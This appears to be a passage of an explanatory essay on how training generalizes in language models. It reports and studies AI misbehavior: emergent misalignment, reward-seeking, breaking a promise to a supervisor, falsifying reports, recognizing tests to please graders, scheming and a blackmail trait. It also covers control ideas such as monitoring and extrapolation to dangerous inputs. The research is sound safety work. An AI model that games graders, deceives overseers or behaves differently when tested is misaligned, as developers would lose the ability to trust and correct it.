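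Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated or loosely related prompts. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user needed cash quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

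Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the correct sets did not. Within each subject, the correct and wrong sets used the same questions, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning itself can explain the difference. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that the wrong answers did more than undo that training.

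Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than an answer written by a badly behaved model. The broad change can't come only from imitating the tone of malicious text. They suggest the training used something the model had already learned.

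#### How common is it?

The rate of misalignment depends heavily on the model and the data. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two smaller models on each of three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary conversations making up half of the training data. Only one of the six resulting models became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18% ± 8 points. The paper attributes the limited misalignment to the ordinary conversations.

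Superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, can also change the result. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase misaligned the model. About 40 safe examples then seemed to reverse this, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

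A standard test of whether a model answers harmful requests also showed no strong effect. Emergent misalignment mainly produced harmful answers to harmless questions, so a test made up only of harmful requests could miss it.

### How narrow training changes other answers

Wang and colleagues explain the effect with personas. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of characters, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice strengthens such a character, because making it more likely is one way to raise the probability of those outputs. The same character would also give bad advice about money.

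The main evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. The researchers looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning, then added or subtracted them to see how the answers changed. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona," was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them.

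In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

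The earlier two-weight model, which learned the weights (1, 2) from the single input (1, 2) with output 5, can illustrate this explanation. Suppose the first input represents "this is code," the second represents "this is a malicious character," and the output measures how harmful the answer is. A question about money activates only the second feature, so its input is (0, 1). The model gives it a harmfulness of 2, although no training example had this input. If the training data also includes an ordinary conversation with input (0, 1) and output 0, the only weights that fit both examples are (5, 0), and the model gives harmful answers only for code. Mixing in ordinary conversations might work for a similar reason, because it brings ordinary questions inside the support of the fine-tuning data.

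No single feature reproduced any model's full pattern of behavior, and the pattern varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that misalignment also varied across questions, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterward. Adding or subtracting a feature shows that it can control the answers, but not that fine-tuning changes them only through that feature.

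Further training can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on four correct examples at a time. Secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice kept some of the original habit and was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Repeating this experiment with matched lengths would be useful, given what Rao and colleagues found about answer length.

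### Following the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can always aim for another proxy, namely whatever its grader rewards, instead of what its designers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The two aims produce identical behavior whenever the grader rewards what the designers intended, so the researchers had to distinguish them.

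Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders reward a programming style called list comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If f is the first style, the grader gap is

rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative.

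Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so greater familiarity with one style can't by itself explain a large gap. The contrast also addresses the possibility that a model learns what the grader likes and infers that users like it too. The researchers put the claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test.

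They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap rose during training. Gaps between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader, such as users and a fictional EU law, stayed comparatively flat. The models had therefore not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

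A test of honesty had higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other it is the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
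|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late model had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate. The large change therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty. These made the model keep its promise even though its developers supposedly wanted the task done, but its honesty depended on a condition that might not hold elsewhere. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

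To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. According to their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the gap for each copy on a set of short programming tasks favored the authority it had been trained to please. In another version of gpt-oss-120b, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The gap changed far less in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

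In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to a different model, Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same trend. Both results can be right, since the models and their training differ in many ways. But one training run at one company is not enough to conclude that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seeking.

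### Does varied training make reward-seeking more likely?

In CoinRun, a few levels with randomly placed coins were enough to separate the intended goal of reaching the coin from the proxy of running to the right. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may not work against reward-seeking. Running to the right fails in some possible levels, but doing what the grader rewards earns a high score in every graded environment, including any that developers add to expose it.

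Varied training might even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

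A simplified calculation, not taken from either model, illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that in each environment the model uses a habit suited to that environment in 20 of every 100 attempts, and reasons about what the grader will reward in 1 of every 100. Both approaches succeed, and each success reinforces the approach that produced it. If all 1,000 attempts are in one environment, the habit is reinforced 200 times and reward-seeking 10 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit is reinforced only twice, while reward-seeking is still reinforced 10 times because it is the same strategy everywhere. Reward-seeking is reinforced more than any single habit once there are more than 20 environments.

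If reward-seeking started ten times rarer, it would need 200 environments to overtake the other approaches. *Physics of RL* similarly finds that greater variety can compensate for a lower starting probability. The estimate of 200 leaves out changes in the frequencies during training, which would speed up whichever approach is ahead.

However, the argument compares reward-seeking only with narrow habits. Working out what the user wants is also a single strategy that applies everywhere. If the model uses it in 20 of every 100 attempts, training reinforces that strategy 200 times, whether there is one environment or a hundred. The same is true of checking one's work and doing arithmetic. Variety therefore favors general strategies as a group, and we can't infer from the prediction which of them will become dominant.

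Reward-seeking gains an advantage over the intended strategy of following the user's wishes when graders make mistakes. If a grader rewards the wrong behavior in 5% of attempts, a reward-seeking model earns reward in those attempts that a model following the user's wishes loses. More varied training could increase this advantage if it adds environments with unreliable graders, or reduce it if the added graders are better. How often the model uses each strategy before graded training also matters, and pretraining on text about how AI models are graded could make reward-seeking more common at that point.

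The o3 results fit the prediction only loosely. Reward-seeking increased with the amount of training, but the prediction is about the variety of environments when the amount of training is fixed. A direct test would train some copies of a model on a few environments and others on many, for the same length of time and with equally accurate graders, and then measure the grader gap in each copy.

### Do values generalize as readily as skills?

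One view is that skills carry over to new situations more readily than values. An agent needs to avoid pits whether it is heading for the coin or the wall, so every level trains that skill, but only levels where the two goals conflict can train the right goal. The game experiments support this view, since the agents kept their skills and lost the intended goal.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report something similar for language models. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, although the training data covered neither subject. But it also became easier to get harmful answers from the model, which made excuses for complying in its reasoning, such as that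 the answer was "for educational purposes." The loss of safety was much smaller when the training examples left out the long reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning habits that improved the model's coding also helped it justify harmful answers.

The opposing view is that good behavior can also spread widely if training targets it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run at OpenAI and added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Their model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a model that had the same amount of training without these conversations. The benchmarks measured deception, cheating and harmful advice, among other things.

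The improvement also extended to subjects the added conversations didn't cover. The model improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health when all the added conversations were about health, and it improved on health when the researchers left out health and science. Prompts to play a harmful character were also less effective at making it behave badly, while prompts that asked for helpful behavior worked as well as before.

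In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their artificial training conversations were not good enough to improve newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ren and colleagues trained a skill and then measured a value that their data did not mention, while Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the values themselves. A fair comparison would give a model equal amounts of training in a skill and in a value, then test both equally far from the training data. Emergent misalignment is also evidence that values can spread well beyond the situations in which a model learned them, since training on a few thousand pieces of bad car advice changed answers about crime and politics. The values that spread are not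 always the ones the designers wanted.

Verifying that a value has carried over is also harder. A coding test runs the program, but a test of honesty usually relies on a grader's judgment of what the model wrote. A reward-seeking model could do well on many of the 53 benchmarks because it had learned what graders of honesty and safety look for. The improvement is therefore good evidence that a model behaves better when graded, but weaker evidence about how it behaves when nobody is checking. Measuring the grader gap in the model trained by Jagadeesh and colleagues could help show whether it learned the values themselves or what graders look for.

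### How close are the experiments to deployed systems?

The o3 versions with the large grader gap had received no safety training, so we can't infer from their rates how often a released model would break a promise. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might only teach the model which behavior safety graders reward, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

The datasets that cause emergent misalignment are also unusual in that all of their thousands of answers are wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Fine-tuning on text written by people caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. A developer who checks the data reasonably well might therefore never see the effect.

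But a standard test can also miss a change that has already happened. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

Models may also recognize the tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a trap and chose the user because they expected graders to reward that. These hand-picked examples don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a low score on such a test could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it recognized the test. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking relative to a particular set of inputs, since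 the same model might follow users in ordinary conversation and graders in tasks that resemble its training. A rate measured on programming tasks therefore may not hold in the model's other uses.

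## Would a theory of data be enough for alignment?

AI developers try to give a model good values mainly by choosing what to train it on. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) argues that every practical alignment technique is an ordinary training technique with different data. Training a model to predict the next token in web text gives it general abilities, and the same training on examples of helpful answers turns it into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, rewards from an automatic checker improve a model's mathematics, while rewards based on people's preferences change how it treats users.

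Data-centric theory explains a network's behavior mainly by the structure of its training data. If networks differ only in that data, a theory of data might be all we need for alignment, which means making AI systems try to do what people want.

### The case for looking at the data

Hoogland gives two reasons to think that the data matter most. Training one architecture on different datasets produces completely different models, and different architectures trained on the same data often develop similar internal representations. Simon and colleagues collect similar evidence. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images if they get the same data, computation and training recipe. As language models improve, their representations also become more like those of image models.

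Datasets also have a lot in common. In many languages, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. Many images and sounds share statistical patterns too. These regularities may explain why one training method works on such different data.

Another argument starts from the failures of existing theory. *Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a paper in which Simon and colleagues predict a scientific theory of deep learning. The reviewer liked the paper but doubted that such theory had been of much practical use. A commenter argued that theories of the learning process are now sophisticated but still explain little about leading language models, so the complexity that matters is probably in the data.

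The reviewer replied that this was already clear in 2016, when an experiment showed that networks can easily fit random labels. A network that memorizes random labels can't predict new ones, but the same architecture and training method generalize well with real labels, so any explanation of generalization has to include what the network is learning. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data should succeed where theories of learning had failed, since there may be no compact explanation of either kind.

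They also disagreed about what the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The commenter took it to mean that generalization must reflect structure shared by the pretraining data and the new task. The reviewer answered that generalization must equally reflect the learner's inductive bias, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The reviewer is right, because success also depends on whether the learner's bias suits the task.

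Simon and colleagues hold that we need both a theory of data and a theory of how models learn from it. Neither is finished. The post *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, calls no existing theory of data satisfying and names single-index models as the closest attempt. In these models the output is g(w · x), so it depends on only one weighted sum of the inputs. Researchers have shown how the choice of g affects how hard it is to find the weights w. But that difficulty also depends on the learning algorithm, so even this theory of data is partly a theory of learning.

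### Where a theory of data stops

The single-index model also shows the limit of any such theory. If w · x always lies between −1 and 1 in training, even a perfect description of the data covers g only on that interval and doesn't determine its value at 2.

A theory that uses only the training distribution must predict the same output for every learner trained on that distribution, however detailed its description of the data. So when two learners disagree on an input outside the support, as transformers and feedforward networks did on the unseen strings in the conjunction task, the theory is wrong about at least one of them. Inside the support, learners that approach the lowest possible loss must agree, which may be why data-centric theory looks so convincing on familiar inputs.

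Hoogland's comparison of data with architecture also depends on how much each varies. If rectangles have lengths from 1 to 100 meters and widths from 1 to 2 meters, length accounts for most of the differences in area, even though area depends on length and width in the same way. Similarly, datasets range from novels to protein sequences, while the architectures that researchers compare have all been selected over years for working well. Simon and colleagues add that the apparent convergence of representations depends on how researchers measure similarity.

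The effect of a dataset can depend on the starting weights of the model trained on it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, describe subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though the outputs are unrelated to the trait. This happens when the student and teacher started from the same weights. A theory that described only the text would not predict this.

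#### Does broad pretraining close the gap?

A defender of data-centric theory can reply that real training data are much richer than strings of bits. Web text contains so many kinds of problems that a new task nearly always shares structure with some of them, so a theory of natural data would also describe the new task. This is a good reply, and it fits the finding that pretraining on ordinary text and code helped a small model add longer numbers.

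But we would still need to know which structure in the data the model will use. Writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but the LessWrong commenter concedes that nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks alone. A large body of text also supports many continuations. It contains both honest and deceitful characters, and a theory of data could describe both perfectly without predicting which a model will resemble after fine-tuning.

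The starting point of fine-tuning also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how a small initial advantage can grow during reinforcement learning. Suppose a model uses strategy A in 10% of its attempts and strategy B in 5%. Both always succeed, and everything else it tries fails. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each strategy's score rises in proportion to how often the model uses it and how far its reward exceeds the average. By the time 90% of attempts succeed, A is about seven times as common as B. If the starting percentages are reversed, B becomes about seven times as common as A, even though the tasks and rewards are the same.

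Pretraining data largely determine those starting percentages, but we need a theory of learning to derive the 10% and 5% from the text, and then to derive the seven-to-one ratio from those percentages.

### The argument that alignment needs a theory

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behavior. Their reasoning can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

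1. Deployed AI systems will encounter situations that their training did not cover.
2. In some of these situations, their behavior will matter a great deal.
3. Developers can't test all of these situations beforehand.
4. Good behavior in training doesn't guarantee good behavior in the other situations.
5. Therefore, to be confident that a system is safe, we need to understand how training determines what it does in situations that neither training nor testing covered.

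Nobody can list the situations that pretraining covers, so the first premise is harder to check than a claim about sequence length. It is still very plausible, because every deployment happens after developers collect the training data, and AI systems change the world they act in. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning a model's actions also affect what data it receives. The argument doesn't require a strict boundary, because developers have the same problem if a situation was possible in training but too rare to influence the model.

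The second premise isn't true of most unfamiliar inputs. A new slang word, for example, rarely leads to disaster. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could succeed in acting against its developers. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how capable the system is and what it can access. A chatbot that can only answer questions about train times will encounter few dangerous inputs, but an agent that runs a company's computers may encounter many.

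Testing has statistical limits even with familiar inputs. If a model passes a million independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million at 95% confidence. A system that handles a billion requests a day could then fail 3,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests and the real requests come from the same distribution. Tests for dangerous inputs can't meet that assumption, because a test in which the model could really cause harm would be dangerous. Developers can simulate such situations, but a capable model may detect the simulation.

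The earlier experiments on goals support the fourth premise. The CoinRun agents earned full reward in training and then ran past the coin.

Developers need some justified assumption about how a network's behavior carries over from training to new situations, but a mathematical theory is only one possible justification. An empirical rule could also justify the assumption if the rule had held across many comparable changes of situation.

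#### Is experiment enough?

Recent evidence supports the empirical approach. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers had developed in up to eight hours.

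The researchers got these results without needing to explain why the methods carried over. But they chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, and they distinguish these from problems where people can't easily judge success. The results are therefore good evidence that experiments can fix known failures, but weaker evidence about situations nobody has managed to test.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI with steam engines, which engineers first improved by trial and error. As pressures rose, boilers exploded, and engineers eventually needed thermodynamics to make the machines safe. Hoogland writes that after an explosion on a steamboat in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. These precautions came decades before the theory, so the example also supports the view that experiment is enough.

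Pressure tests work because an engineer can raise a boiler's pressure above its working level in an empty yard, and the boiler responds to pressure there just as it would on a boat. The comparison with models is less reassuring because developers have no similar way to expose a model to more danger than it will meet in use, and the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

### Can developers avoid relying on extrapolation?

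The most direct remedy is to widen the training data. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures. But developers have to know what to add, and just 40 yes-or-no features can combine into about a trillion different situations. The same additions may also work on one model but not another, as Samyani and Jozdien found when they trained models on good traits.

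Removing bad examples can be just as unpredictable. Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, studied traits that a version of Gemini acquired when it was fine-tuned on a teacher model's answers. The traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. The teacher's other answers apparently still carried the traits. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which examples were responsible.

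Developers can also monitor a system in use and retrain it when it fails. Each observed failure then becomes training data, so the support grows to include situations that the system encounters. This works well for frequent, visible and reversible mistakes, such as wrong answers about a new product, but not if the first failure is irreversible or nobody notices it. If the monitor is a neural network, it also has to recognize kinds of misbehavior that were absent from its own training data.

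A more cautious approach is to look for where an alignment plan relies on unexplained generalization. If developers reward a model for good answers to questions they can check, then trust its answers to questions they can't, their plan depends on good behavior carrying over from the first kind of question to the second. Researchers face the same problem when they train one model to explain another's internal activity, because they can train it only on questions with known answers but want to use it on questions without them. Developers can try to remove this reliance on generalization, reduce it or test thoroughly whether the generalization holds. For example, they might require a person to approve every bank transfer instead of trusting the model to recognize fraud.

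Every plan that uses neural networks relies on some generalization, and refusing to rely on any would rule out methods that plainly work. The approach is more useful for comparing plans. Carlsmith's own plan begins by making sure that an AI system follows instructions on safe inputs. It also aims to prevent rogue behavior on dangerous inputs, so it clearly depends on good behavior carrying over from the safe inputs to the dangerous ones.

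### What are the current theories able to predict?

Singular learning theory connects the data, the model and the complexity of its solutions in one formula. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want to use the theory to learn how to infer from a network's internal structure how it will generalize, and how to choose data that produce the structure they want.

The theory also suggests how alignment could fail even when the data specify the right behavior. When examples are few, the Bayesian posterior can give more weight to a simple solution than to a slightly more accurate one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues ask what would happen if the simple solution were misaligned and the accurate one aligned. They add that compressing a model to fit on a phone tends to make it simpler but less accurate, which could make the problem worse. Unlike a difference confined to inputs outside the support, this failure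 could in principle show up in tests on familiar inputs, because the simple solution has a higher loss.

Hoogland acknowledges the gap between the Bayesian learning that the formula describes and gradient descent, and proposes to check the theory's predictions in real networks. Commenters on the post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagree about how serious the gap is. One expects the posterior to describe much of what gradient descent does. Another doubts that the formula's two main terms are the largest when networks begin to generalize. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in the complexity λ contributes only about 9 to the total, so a larger opposing difference in the omitted terms would reverse the prediction.

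Learning mechanics, the theory that Simon and colleagues expect to emerge, would aim instead to describe the training process through summary quantities such as the average loss. Physicists describe a gas in a similar way, by its temperature and pressure rather than by the motion of each molecule. The theory's best-known practical success is a rule for adjusting settings such as the learning rate to the width of a network, which lets developers find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one.

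*Maybe I was too harsh* partly retracts *Quick Paper Review*, by the same author. After reading more of the research behind this rule, the author credits the work with steady progress and with predictions confirmed in practice, but still doubts that its main use will be in safety.

Averages can hide the behavior that matters most for alignment. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, and its loss on each of those inputs is higher by 5. Its average loss rises by only 0.000005. Language models that differed only in their random seeds had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008, over a thousand times as much. A theory could therefore predict the average loss accurately and still fail to predict the dangerous behavior. Predicting the average over dangerous inputs alone would be much more useful, but learning mechanics has so far mostly succeeded in explaining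 performance on familiar data.

### Can low-level biases explain scheming?

A scheming model behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue other aims later. The biases theorists understand best concern far simpler properties. For example, a preference for low-degree polynomials explains errors on products of bits, but nobody knows how to write scheming as a polynomial, or whether that polynomial would have a lower degree than one for honesty.

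Simon and colleagues partly accept this objection. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They think all three are probably necessary, and that the study of mechanisms connects the other two. The comparison should lower our expectations of learning mechanics, since no one predicts whether a person will lie from the physics of their neurons.

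Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research, starts from traits instead of weights. Its developers have tested it on several training setups, and they hope that measuring training pressures will help settle arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* proposes three quantities that might govern whether reward-seeking spreads: how well a model performs when it reasons about the grader, how quickly it improves at this, and how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. The paper expresses doubt that its assumptions could be checked on existing large training runs. It suggests fine-tuning small language models in a setting where reward-seeking gives them a known advantage, then comparing how training proceeds with what the equations predict.

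The toy model is still much simpler than a real training run. In it, every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. Even if the equations worked for reward-seeking, scheming might need different ones, because a schemer's success depends on what its overseers can see. But this research at least concerns the traits people worry about.

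### What would a useful prediction contain?

*Quick Paper Review* criticizes theorists for using learning mechanics mostly to explain known results. Researchers can easily find some measure of simplicity that fits a known result, so a theory is more credible if they state its prediction before the test.

The prediction also has to specify the training method and the inputs. A program that generates 500 scenarios of a kind absent from training would be specific enough, but "unfamiliar situations" is too vague. The behavior has to be definite enough for different judges to agree on whether it occurred. They could agree on whether "the model uses the tool it promised not to use", but not on whether "the model is misaligned". The data-centric idea that fine-tuning adjusts a model's picture of the world is also too vague, and the commenter who gave it as an example admits it would be hard to prove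 wrong.

Finally, the prediction needs a clearly defined probability. A 10% rate of broken promises could mean that one training run in ten produces a model that always breaks them, or that every model breaks them a tenth of the time. Developers can train several models and discard the bad ones in the first case, but this doesn't help in the second, because all the models are equally bad. A complete prediction might be that, of 20 models trained with different seeds, 12 to 16 will break the promise in more than half of the 500 scenarios.

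If a theory gives probabilities, we can also compare it with guessing. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Lower is better, so forecasts of 90% beat forecasts of 50% on average only if the events happen more than 70% of the time.

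Some theories of length generalization come close to this standard. Researchers can predict whether transformers trained on a regular language will succeed on longer strings by checking whether the language has a C-RASP program. They can do this before training any transformers, but the check doesn't predict what share of training runs will succeed.

Predictions about values are less complete. Højmark and colleagues hypothesized that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking. The growing grader gap in o3 fits this hypothesis, which predicted the direction of the change but not its size or which other training runs should show it. So when vigji found no such trend in Olmo 3, it was unclear whether the result counted against the hypothesis or fell outside its scope.
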